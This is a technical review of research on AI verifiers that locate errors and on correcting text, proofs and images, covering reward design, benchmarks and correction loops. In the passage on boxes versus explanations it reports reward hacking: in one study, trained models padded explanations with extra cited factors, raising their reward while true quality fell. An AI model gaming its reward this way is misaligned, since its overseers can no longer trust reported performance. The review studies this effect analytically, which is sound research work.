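Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by averaging many noisy estimates of how to change it, called gradients, each computed from one sampled answer. Let g be the gradient for the location alone, with mean μ and variance V. In decoupled training, each answer to a location task contributes g. In joint training, it contributes A × g, where A is 1 if the verdict is right, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it is wrong.

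Zhang, Liu and colleagues compare the two by their signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean divided by the variance. For decoupled training this is |μ|² / V. The joint version takes three steps, if A is independent of g:

1. The mean shrinks from μ to pμ, because a share 1 − p of the gradients become zero.
2. The average squared length of the gradients shrinks from V + |μ|² to p(V + |μ|²).
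3. Subtracting the squared mean, p²|μ|², leaves a variance of pV + p(1 − p)|μ|².

Dividing the squared mean by this variance gives

joint signal-to-noise ratio = p|μ|² / (V + (1 − p)|μ|²)

If the verdict accuracy is 0.65, the squared mean gradient is 1 and the variance is 4, decoupled training has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 / 4 = 0.25. Joint training has a ratio of 0.65 / (4 + 0.35), or about 0.15. Averaging over more answers reduces the noise, but joint training would need about 1.7 times as many answers as decoupled training to reach the same ratio.

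Only faulty images have an error location to learn, so the verifier's accuracy on those images is what matters here. A verifier that rejects only 20% of them would have a ratio of about 0.04, compared with 0.22 for one that rejects 90%. Decoupling should therefore matter less as verdicts improve. For this reason, Zhang, Liu and colleagues expect joint training to harm larger models somewhat less.

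The derivation assumes that A and g are independent, which is doubtful. An obvious error is easier to detect and locate, so correct verdicts and good boxes probably tend to occur on the same images. In the extreme case, the verifier never places a box correctly on an image it would accept, so g is already zero whenever A is zero and joint training loses nothing. The proof also uses raw rewards, whereas the training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average. The theorem gives a reason to expect a weaker signal but doesn't establish how much weaker.

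The joint formula has another drawback, which the theorems don't cover. A correct "false" with a badly placed box gets the same main reward as a wrong verdict, while a correct "true" needs no box. If the verifier places 37.5% of its boxes correctly, "false" has a higher expected reward than "true" only when the verifier is at least 73% sure that the image is faulty. Joint training could therefore push a verifier that is bad at drawing boxes towards accepting doubtful images. ViVerBench's overall accuracy combines false alarms and missed errors, so it can't show whether this happened.

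### Why text verifiers use a joint reward

Most researchers who train text verifiers make the reward for a verifier's reasons depend on its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict, as DeepSeek does. Trained this way, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 79.1% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% when only its verdicts were rewarded. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts stopped agreeing with its reasoning.

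*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version. A right verdict gets 1 plus a bonus for the quality of the critique. A wrong verdict gets 0 however good the critique is, because Li and colleagues argue that rewarding the critique in that case would invite reward hacking. To calculate the bonus, one model lists the key points that a good critique should cover, and another checks which of them the critique covers, misses or misstates. With the bonus, the share of right verdicts that came with unreliable critiques fell from 25.8% to 17.1%, and average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 68.2% to 70.3%. In Li and colleagues' tests, rewarding critiques didn't always help. The method that Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed scored 66.3% on one model, compared with 65.9% for verdict-only training, and 67.2% on another, compared with 67.4%.

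These results don't necessarily conflict with decoupling. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a wrong choice between two answers almost always came with a flawed critique, so ignoring critiques that lead to wrong verdicts discards very little useful training signal, as in the extreme case above. But a vision-language model told to mark the error in a faulty image may well find it, even if it would have accepted the image when asked for a verdict. Decoupled training also still rewards verdicts, unlike training that rewards reasons alone. However, it doesn't require the verdict and the box to agree, so a verifier that can mark an error when told to look for one may still approve the image.

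### Better boxes, slightly better verdicts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained OmniVerifier-7B and the newer vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B in both ways. To measure how well the models located errors, they used 400 held-out faulty images, half generated and half photographs, and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.6. OmniVerifier-M1 is the decoupled version of Qwen3-VL 8B.

| Verifier | Boxes correct, generated images | Boxes correct, photographs | Verdict accuracy, ViVerBench |
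|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 0.290 | 0.265 | 0.650 |
| with joint training | 0.545 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
| with decoupled training | 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.654 |
| with joint training | 0.665 | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| with decoupled training (OmniVerifier-M1) | 0.780 | 0.725 | 0.680 |

Most of Qwen3-VL's improvement in locating errors came with joint training, so the location reward works even when it depends on the verdict. Decoupled training added another 23 correct boxes on the 200 generated images and 24 on the 200 photographs. The skill also carried over to RefCOCO, a standard test in which a model draws a box around a described object. Accuracy rose from 0.831 to 0.847 with joint training and to 0.866 with decoupled training. Every image in the 400-image test had an error, so that test doesn't measure false alarms.

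Verdicts improved much less. Decoupled training raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on ViVerBench by 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 40 points for boxes. The advantage over joint training was only 0.9 points, or roughly 32 items. But it appeared with both models and remained when both methods used the same batch size, so the extra copies in each batch don't explain it.

The gains were largest on tasks where knowing the location of things helps. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.489 to 0.565 on counting and from 0.642 to 0.717 on spatial relationships. It fell from 0.420 to 0.380 on mazes, from 0.562 to 0.527 on abstract patterns, from 0.604 to 0.583 on static physics and from 0.671 to 0.652 on robotics. OmniVerifier-7B got worse on six of the 16 tasks, including robotics, where its score fell from 0.728 to 0.589. A box could mark the wrong move in a maze with an illegal route, but finding that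 move requires following the route, and the training data had no examples of that kind.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in verdicts came from the boxes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't train Qwen3-VL on the same images with a verdict-only reward, so more training on verdicts could explain some of the improvement. OmniVerifier-7B provides a partial check. It had already had verdict-only training on this kind of data and still gained 1.8 points with decoupled training, although it also received 80 more training steps.

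### Boxes compared with explanations as a reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report, as one of their two main findings, that boxes "outperform textual explanations" as the basis for meta-verification. To test this, they used joint training on each model with a box reward and, separately, with a reward for written explanations. For the explanation reward, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether the verifier's explanation meant the same as the reference.

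The verdicts were equally accurate. Qwen3-VL scored 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with explanations, and OmniVerifier-7B scored 0.661 and 0.662. A third version, which only had to place a point inside the known box, did just as well. The measured advantage of boxes was efficiency. Computing the reward took 0.021 milliseconds per answer with boxes and 20.2 milliseconds with the language model. A full training step for Qwen3-VL took 8.74 minutes instead of 11.08, which saves about three hours over 80 steps on 16 processors. Boxes also reduced the memory needed on each processor from 58.3 to 49.9 gigabytes.

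A second argument for boxes is that a fixed rule prevents reward hacking, whereas a verifier may learn to exploit a language model acting as judge. The equal scores give no sign that this happened with explanations, and fixed rules can also be exploited. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a rule that checked whether the factors cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra factors carried no penalty, so the models learned to cite about eight, even in a case where three were enough. The reward rose to 0.940 while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Quality also fell in all ten later runs, though by varying amounts. In their main experiment, using a language model as judge did not lower quality.

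IoU resists this kind of padding, because a larger box covers more area outside the error and scores lower. But it checks only the location, so a verifier that draws a box around the green mug and says the handle is wrong gets the full reward, even if the only mistake is the colour. DeepSeek's meta-verifier would penalise that invented reason. Boxes therefore suit systems that need a region to edit, such as M1-TTS, the image repair system that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built around their verifier, although M1-TTS also needs a correct edit instruction, which the box reward doesn't check.

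### Planted errors and natural ones

OmniVerifier-M1 was trained on images that each had one deliberate error. Generators make messier mistakes and sometimes combine mismatches and artefacts in one image. The two methods used to add the deliberate errors produce only mismatches, so M1 had no direct training on artefacts.

Planted errors also have much clearer locations than natural faults, which even people often disagree about where to mark. M1 placed 72.5% to 78% of its boxes correctly at an IoU of 0.6, while the model that Gao and colleagues trained on human-marked faults reached only 30.2% at the easier threshold of 0.5. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but M1's higher figures are probably due in large part to having one known error per image, so they are poor evidence that it would locate a generator's own mistakes equally well.

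Erasing an object may also leave traces, such as a blurred patch or a shadow with nothing to cast it. A verifier could learn to look for these without checking the prompt. One test would be to erase an object that the prompt never mentions and see whether the verifier still marks the gap. Half of the location test used photographs, but these also contained planted errors, so the results don't show whether the verifier relies on such traces.

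Training on planted errors may fail even when they closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a multiplication experiment with about 100,000 planted wrong steps in the training data. These included nearly all of the errors found in 100 solutions where the model had made its own calculation mistakes, yet the training did not teach the model to correct itself. Correcting one's own work is a different task from checking another model's, but the result is a reason not to judge planted errors only by how realistic they look.

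Training on natural errors can make a verifier reject more valid proofs. Kong and colleagues collected proofs written by language models and selected those that an existing verifier judged inconsistently. Most of these difficult proofs turned out to be flawed. Adding more of them to the training data raised the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. The verifier then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. Planted errors avoid this imbalance because every faulty example has a sound counterpart.

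## Correcting reasoning and text once the error is located

A generator that restarts a solution from the blamed step has to write something different the second time. If it always picks the most probable next word, it will repeat the bad subtraction in the jar problem, because it is continuing from the same two steps. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) therefore raised the model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, while it rewrote the blamed step. The model had up to eight tries to produce a different step, and then finished the solution at the normal temperature.

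If the verifier marks a step after the first error, the error stays in the solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a Qwen model trying to find the distance between two parallel lines. The model chose an unsuitable method in step 3 but marked step 4 as the error, so its second attempt kept the method and produced another wrong answer. It then marked step 3, started again from step 2 and got the right answer. Across all the experiments, new attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often when they started before the first error as when they started after it. Some of this difference may arise because errors are easier to locate in easier problems.

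Keeping the early steps also saves computation. In the same experiments, it took 30% fewer tokens than complete rewrites would have. Even so, locating errors and rewriting added about 8,700 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 1,300 for the original solution.

### Finding mistakes and correcting them in 2023

Tyen and colleagues wanted to know whether models failed to correct themselves because they couldn't find their mistakes or because they couldn't fix them. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four kinds, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket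 solutions.

Models at the time were bad at finding these mistakes. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9% of the solutions. Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake and had it rewrite the solution from there. For comparison, they repeated the test with random locations.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
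|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The model corrected between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true error location as when given a random one. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of knowing where the error is from that of knowing there is one, because the random "location" was sometimes "no mistake", in which case the model kept its original solution.

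Even when the model was given the true location of the error, some right answers became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. In one word-sorting example, the model dropped "hypochlorite" from its list in step 4 but included it in the right place in the final answer. Rewriting from step 4 could make that answer wrong.

### When repair lowers accuracy

Whether repair helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let a be the initial accuracy, f the share of right answers that the verifier wrongly rejects, and b the chance that a needless repair breaks a right answer. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the verifier detects, and s the chance that a repair then succeeds. After one round,

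new accuracy = a(1 − fb) + (1 − a)rs

As a made-up example, take a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and s = 0.5. A fairly good verifier, with f = 0.1 and r = 0.6, gives 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.769. A poor one, with f = 0.4 and r = 0.3, gives 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.661, which is worse than no repair.

Repair raises accuracy only if rs / fb is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the generator's initial accuracy. For the better verifier, rs / fb is 10, so the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 91%. If the generator is right 95% of the time, repair with this verifier lowers its accuracy to 93.7%. Tyen and colleagues give a similar example from their results. Given the true error locations, a model that was right on 50% of the object-tracking puzzles would rise to 68.6%, but one that was right on 99% would fall to 92.8%.

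In the formula, the verdict determines f and r. The location mainly affects s, because a repair that starts in the wrong place is less likely to work.

When models check their own work, the right answers they break can nearly offset the wrong ones they fix. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models with no outside verifier corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and broke 3.9% of their right ones. At those rates, repair lowers overall accuracy if more than about 73% of the initial answers were right. False alarms also became more common in later rounds, probably in part because the right answers still being checked were ones the model had already doubted.

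One way to limit the damage from a bad verifier is to let its scores influence the solution without deciding it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this while the generator is still writing. Each proposed step gets two scores, one estimating whether the step is correct and the other whether the solution can still reach the right answer from there. The second score is needed because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. At the basic setting, the system accepts a step with a probability equal to the product of its two scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give it a 45% chance. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. Because both choices are random, a correct step that was scored too low can still be used.

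The system writes several solutions this way and takes the most common answer. Fadeeva and colleagues report that this is more accurate on average than scoring only finished solutions or keeping only the top-scoring partial ones. At the basic setting, about 46% of steps had five rejections in a row, so the final random choice seems to matter a lot, although they call such runs "relatively infrequent".

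### What a location adds to a verdict

A correct verdict alone often does little to help a model find the right answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (*Reflection or Re-Generation?*, 2026) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, then told them only whether each answer was right or wrong. With four options, a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the others would correct 33.3% of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-405B corrected 16.8%, Mistral Large 17.1%, GPT-4o 33.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, corrected 41.3%. Much of the benefit of the feedback came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time.

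*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* compares two versions of a repair system that differ only in how the model states where the error is. Both versions started with the same wrong solutions and the answer key's verdict that they were wrong. In one version the model named a numbered step, and in the other it quoted the faulty passage from unnumbered text. The numbered version corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions. One reason is that 26.9% of the attempts to quote the error gave no usable location, compared with 0.8% of the attempts to name a step.

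The total gains in that experiment are harder to interpret because the models had up to ten tries, each checked against the answer key. A small Llama model's score rose from 21% to 67% on multiple-choice science questions, where repeated guessing helps a lot. Its score rose only from 9% to 25% on competition mathematics with open answers.

Giving a model an unreliable error location may be worse than giving it none. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models correct their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, with and without a hint about where the error was. The models generated the hints themselves, so many may have been wrong. With hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without.

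### Rewriting marked phrases

The clearest test of how much knowing an error's location helps to correct it comes from translation and other writing tasks. *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) trained a verifier on human-marked errors to list the location, type and severity of each error in a text. A language model then rewrote the text using that list. In other runs, the model received only a score from the same verifier, or only the fact that the verifier had found an error.

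The table covers only texts in which the verifier found an error, so its verdict is the same in every row. The translation columns use MetricX, an automatic measure of quality, and the other two use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

| What the rewriting model received | Chinese to English | English to German | Long answers | Summaries |
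|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 66.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| A request to improve the text | 67.7 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| The verdict that it had an error | 67.6 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| A score | 67.5 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Location, type and severity | 68.8 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

The full list gave the best result every time. The largest gain was on long answers, where the verifier had found an error in 937 of 948 texts. Because nearly every verdict on these answers was "wrong", the verdict alone gave the model almost no information, and the details in the list added more.

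In a separate test on Chinese-to-English translations from other systems, adding only the location of the errors to the verdict raised the score by 0.7 points, and adding their type and severity raised it further. For English-to-German translations, professional translators preferred the version based on the full list 34% of the time and the version based on the verdict alone 18% of the time. They had no preference in the remaining 48%.

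The locations didn't have to be precise. The verifier's marks overlapped only loosely with those of human annotators, with a character-level F1 of 0.24 for German and 0.30 for English. Yet replacing them with the human marks improved the translations by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. This may be because the model rewrites the whole text and can fix words just outside the marked phrase.

A rewrite can also introduce new errors. Xu and colleagues compared three rules for several rounds of rewriting: accept every new version, accept only versions that the verifier scores higher, or use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version early on. If a new version lowers the verifier's score by d points, simulated annealing accepts it with probability

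exp(−d / (nT))

Here n is a constant set to 4, and T starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. If a minor error deducts 1 point and a major one 5, the system initially accepts a version with one additional minor error 73% of the time and one with an additional major error 21% of the time. By the tenth round, these chances fall to 45% and 2%. Accepting a slightly worse version can help the system reach a better one that it couldn't reach through improvements alone. After five rounds, translators preferred the results of simulated annealing 31% of the time and those of the stricter rule 22% of the time.

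A correction should remove errors while keeping useful content. Otherwise, a model could fix a summary with one unsupported sentence by deleting the whole summary. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) therefore requires that a repair not replace the original or delete large parts of it.

### When models don't use correct feedback

Even good feedback doesn't always lead to a correct repair. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on tasks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The feedback explained which step was wrong and how to fix it, and a filter hid the final answer from the models being tested.

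Explaining the error and how to fix it helped much more than saying only "The answer is wrong!" With the explanation, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 46.7% with the verdict alone. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5% compared with 85.9%. Both kinds of feedback relied on the same answer key, so the verdicts were equally reliable. The gain therefore comes from the explanation as a whole, including the advice on how to fix the error.

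All the models still fell short of what Jiang and colleagues estimated they could reach by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell 15 to 25 percentage points short. o4-mini classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not applying clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its classifications.

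Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", but some of it may be a lack of ability. No model exceeded 20% on an artificial task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, and a model can fail that task even if it follows every hint. The researchers found no clear link between the resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Rejecting answers the model had already tried narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

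Some newer models use feedback much better. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements for a good answer. A model passed only if it met every requirement. Over five rounds of revision without feedback, the pass rate rose only from 18.7% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 27.5% to 29.1% for GPT-5, and fell from 8.1% to 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1. When told which requirements they had missed, the models reached 98.4%, 79.0% and 91.4%, respectively.

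Telling a model which requirements it missed doesn't show it where the errors are in the text, and it can reveal part of the answer. A further test partly separates the effect of knowing the requirements from that of knowing which ones to fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% unaided, 75.8% with the whole checklist but no indication of which items it had missed, and 94.7% with only the missed items. Knowing the requirements therefore explains most of the gain, but knowing which ones to fix also helped.

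*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning over several rounds teaches a model to revise its answers in response to comments. But this training doesn't improve the model's first attempts, so it still needs the comments.

### Exact error messages

A proof assistant such as Lean can locate errors more reliably than a language model. If part of a formal proof fails, Lean reports the line and column and usually shows what remains to be proved. It doesn't reject a complete proof that follows its rules, so f in the formula is zero and repair can't break a proof that already works.

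The line that a proof checker such as Lean reports may not be the line that contains the mistake. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. It needs to give a number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k, but it gives mn instead of m + n. Lean accepts this choice and reports the error on the next line, where the model tries to prove that 2m + 2n = 2mn. That equation is false in general, so the model has to change its choice of k and can't fix the proof by rewriting only the reported line.

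An exact error message also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small language models on using software tools and on repairing programs with real error messages. In both settings, showing a model its failed attempt and the error message made it more likely to write the same thing again. When the model had four actions to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the failed text being in the context, where the model could copy it. In program repair, the error message itself made repetition slightly less likely, but not enough to cancel this effect.

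Replacing the failed attempt with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt and restarting from the same context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, for the same reason that Tyen and colleagues had to make the model's choices more random. A repair system should therefore remove the faulty text but keep some information about the error. The largest model Gumaan tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in the much larger models people normally use to write programs and proofs.

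## Correcting images region by region

An error in a picture often affects only part of it, so a system that knows where the error is can redraw that part and keep the rest. M1-TTS, the correction system that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built around their verifier OmniVerifier-M1, does this in a loop:

1. The generator draws an image from the prompt.
2. M1 compares the image with the prompt. If it finds no mismatch, the loop stops.
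3. Otherwise, M1 returns one or more boxes and an instruction built from three operations: add, delete and modify. For the picture with one cat too many, the instruction might be "Delete this cat".
4. An editing model takes the image, the boxes and the instruction, and produces a new image.
5. M1 checks the new image. The loop continues until M1 accepts an image or reaches the limit of ten rounds.

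M1 checks the whole image each time, so it can catch mistakes that an earlier edit introduced. If deleting the cat also turned the red sofa green, the next instruction could be to change the colour back. But M1 learned only from mismatches with the prompt, so it may well accept an image in which the edit left a smear where the cat was.

### How an editor uses a box

Many image editors have to work out which part of a picture a written instruction refers to. Qu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *RePlan*, point out that an editing model may pick the wrong region even when a vision-language model can find the right one. Their system, one of the two editors used in M1-TTS, therefore has a vision-language model plan the edit as a list of boxes, each with its own short instruction. In one example, a user wants to replace the used cup on a cluttered desk with a potted plant. The plan puts one box around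 an empty red cup, with an instruction to replace it, and another around a glass of water, with an instruction to leave it unchanged.

The editing model divides the picture into small patches. As it redraws them, each patch takes in information from the instructions and from other patches. RePlan controls this flow with rules that don't require retraining the editor:

- A patch inside a box receives the instruction for that box and a general instruction for the whole image, but no instructions for other boxes.
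- A patch outside all the boxes receives only the general instruction.
- All patches exchange information with one another.

The last rule keeps the style consistent and the edges of the box smooth. It also lets an edit extend beyond the box, which is sometimes necessary. For example, deleting a cat should also remove its shadow, even if the shadow falls outside the box. But unwanted changes can spread beyond the box too.

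### What the loop adds and what training adds

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested M1-TTS on two benchmarks, WISE, whose prompts require knowledge of the world, and T2I-CoreBench, whose prompts are complex. As a control, they ran the same loop with Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that was trained as a verifier to produce M1.

| System | WISE | T2I-CoreBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, no correction | 0.62 | 0.589 |
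| RePlan as editor, untrained verifier | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| RePlan as editor, M1 | 0.68 | 0.690 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, no correction | 0.83 | 0.782 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 as editor, untrained verifier | 0.86 | 0.787 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 as editor, M1 | 0.88 | 0.800 |

On T2I-CoreBench, correction with M1 raised the score of images first generated by Qwen-Image from 0.589 to 0.690. The loop with the untrained verifier accounts for 0.040 of this gain, and M1's training accounts for the other 0.061. With GPT-Image-1.5, the loop added 0.005 and the training added 0.013. The loop provided a larger share of the gain on WISE, with half of it for Qwen-Image and 0.03 out of 0.05 for GPT-Image-1.5.

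The gain from the loop is harder to interpret for Qwen-Image, because Qwen-Image drew the first image and RePlan edited it. Qu and colleagues have run RePlan on three different editing models, and an editor may be able to draw things that Qwen-Image can't. Some of the 0.040 gain could therefore come from adding a second image model. Letting RePlan revise every image once without a verifier would have been a useful control. The 0.061 gain from training doesn't have this problem, because both verifiers were used with the same editor.

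That 0.061 still doesn't show how much the boxes contributed, because training also improved M1's verdicts, and those verdicts determine which images get edited and when editing stops.

Most of the improvement came on prompts that require reasoning. With RePlan and M1, the T2I-CoreBench score for these prompts rose from 0.493 to 0.626, while the score for prompts that only require combining many elements rose from 0.780 to 0.817. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to M1's world knowledge. If a prompt describes a chemical reaction without naming the result, the verifier can work out what the picture should show and pass that on in words, without a box.

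The editor also limits what the loop can achieve. On WISE's biology prompts, M1 raised GPT-Image-1.5's score from 0.80 to 0.91, but with RePlan the score fell from 0.57 to 0.56. M1 was the verifier in both cases, so RePlan probably could not carry out many of the corrections. With RePlan, nearly all of the gain on WISE came from the cultural (0.62 to 0.71) and chemistry (0.40 to 0.57) prompts.

### Correction with written instructions only

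OmniVerifier-TTS, the earlier system from the same research group, uses a similar loop but no boxes. Its verifier, OmniVerifier-7B, gives a verdict and an explanation. If the verdict is "false", it rewrites the explanation as an editing instruction, such as "Remove one of the three cats". The image model then edits its own picture, again for up to ten rounds.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the system with Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1 on two benchmarks. T2I-ReasonBench has prompts that require reasoning and is scored out of 100. GenEval++ tests colours, counts, positions and sizes, and is scored from 0 to 1. The untrained verifier in the table is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they trained to make OmniVerifier-7B.

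| Method | Qwen-Image, ReasonBench | Qwen-Image, GenEval++ | GPT-Image-1, ReasonBench | GPT-Image-1, GenEval++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.5 | 0.675 | 76.8 | 0.689 |
| Loop, untrained verifier | 57.4 | 0.682 | 77.8 | 0.693 |
| Loop, OmniVerifier-7B | 59.2 | 0.718 | 79.3 | 0.721 |
| Best of ten images | 58.1 | 0.693 | 78.1 | 0.700 |

On T2I-ReasonBench, the loop with an untrained verifier produced about half of Qwen-Image's gain and two fifths of GPT-Image-1's. On GenEval++, nearly all of the gain came from training the verifier.

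In the last row, the generator instead draws ten images from the same prompt, and OmniVerifier-7B compares them in pairs until one is left. Correcting a single image gave better overall scores and took about 47% of the time, partly because the loop can stop as soon as the verifier accepts an image.

The loop's advantage over picking the best of ten is small, though. Scores in each of GenEval++'s seven categories are multiples of 0.025, which suggests 40 prompts per category. If so, out of 280 images, the loop got seven more right than best of ten with Qwen-Image and six more with GPT-Image-1. The comparison may also favour the loop, because OmniVerifier-7B was trained to make true-or-false judgements about one image, not to choose between two.

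These results can't be compared directly with those for M1-TTS, which used different verifiers, editors and benchmarks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that M1-TTS "substantially outperforms" methods that edit without marking a region, but they compare its scores only with those for uncorrected images and for the same loop with an untrained verifier.

### Whether the box itself helps

The M1-TTS and OmniVerifier-TTS experiments show that a trained verifier can guide useful edits. Neither set of experiments runs the same verifier with and without boxes, so they don't show whether the boxes improve the result beyond what the verdict and the instruction achieve.

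Written instructions often already give a location. "Delete the cat on the left" identifies the region about as well as a box does if the cats are far apart. A box should help more when similar objects are close together, as when one of twelve nearly identical cups has the wrong colour. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue this with examples but don't measure it. Qu and colleagues report that RePlan does better than other open editors on cluttered scenes, but its planner also interprets the request before the editor receives it, so the result doesn't show how much the boxes help.

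Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImageRSI*, ran a better-controlled test of written feedback. Their system rewrites the prompt and draws a new image instead of editing the faulty one. A judge model examined a first image for each of 431 requests. The system kept each image the judge accepted and, for each one it rejected, drew one more using one of several strategies. Every strategy therefore started with the same images and verdicts, and could draw the same number of new images. An image passed only if Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the corrections, found that it met every item on a checklist.

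In ImageRSI's evaluation, the first images passed 53.4% of the time. Drawing a second image from the same prompt and keeping the better one raised this to 55.0%, and rewriting the prompt without saying what was wrong raised it to 56.6%. The full method, which names the defects, reached 65.7%. In one case, the request was for a petrol station with the full Shell emblem, including the brand name, on both the canopy and the pump. The judge found that the first image showed the shell without the brand name, and only the strategy that identified this defect fixed it.

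Most of the full method's advantage depends on another feature, a list of the request's requirements that the system writes at the start and keeps fixed so that a rewritten prompt can't drop something the first image got right. When Han and colleagues removed this feature but still named the defects, the pass rate was 57.8%, only 1.2 percentage points (about five images) higher than with the general request to revise. They didn't test a version that kept the requirements fixed without naming the defects, so how much naming them helps on its own is unknown. The result suggests that protecting what is already right matters as much as pointing to what is wrong, and a box given to an image editor is meant to do both.

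### Boxes compared with heatmaps

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared three ways of correcting an image with GPT-Image-1.5. In the first, the editor received a copy of the image with their SDG detector's boxes drawn on it, along with a written description of each fault. In the second, it received feedback based on ImageDoctor's heatmaps. In the third, it received only the original prompt. Two annotators compared the results in pairs without knowing which method had produced each image.

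| Comparison, 873 images | SDG better | Same | SDG worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDG or heatmap feedback | 11.0% | 85.1% | 3.9% |
| SDG or the prompt alone | 10.3% | 86.9% | 2.8% |

The percentages correspond to 96 wins and 34 losses against heatmap feedback, and 90 wins and 24 losses against the prompt alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain these margins. But in about six out of seven cases, the annotators saw no difference in quality, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute to a strong editor and good starting images. With GPT-Image-1.5, the detector would therefore make a visible difference to only a minority of images, and would make some of those worse.

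The SDG detector also differs from ImageDoctor in more than its use of boxes. It was trained on newer images and finds more mismatches, so the 11.0% might come from better detection or clearer descriptions. The same descriptions might have worked equally well without boxes.

### Counting faults with the same detector

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran the SDG detector on the images before and after editing. The number of boxes fell by 37.6% with SDG feedback, 30.7% with the prompt alone and 25.8% with heatmap feedback. The total importance of the reported faults fell by 42.4%, 34.2% and 30.4%, respectively.

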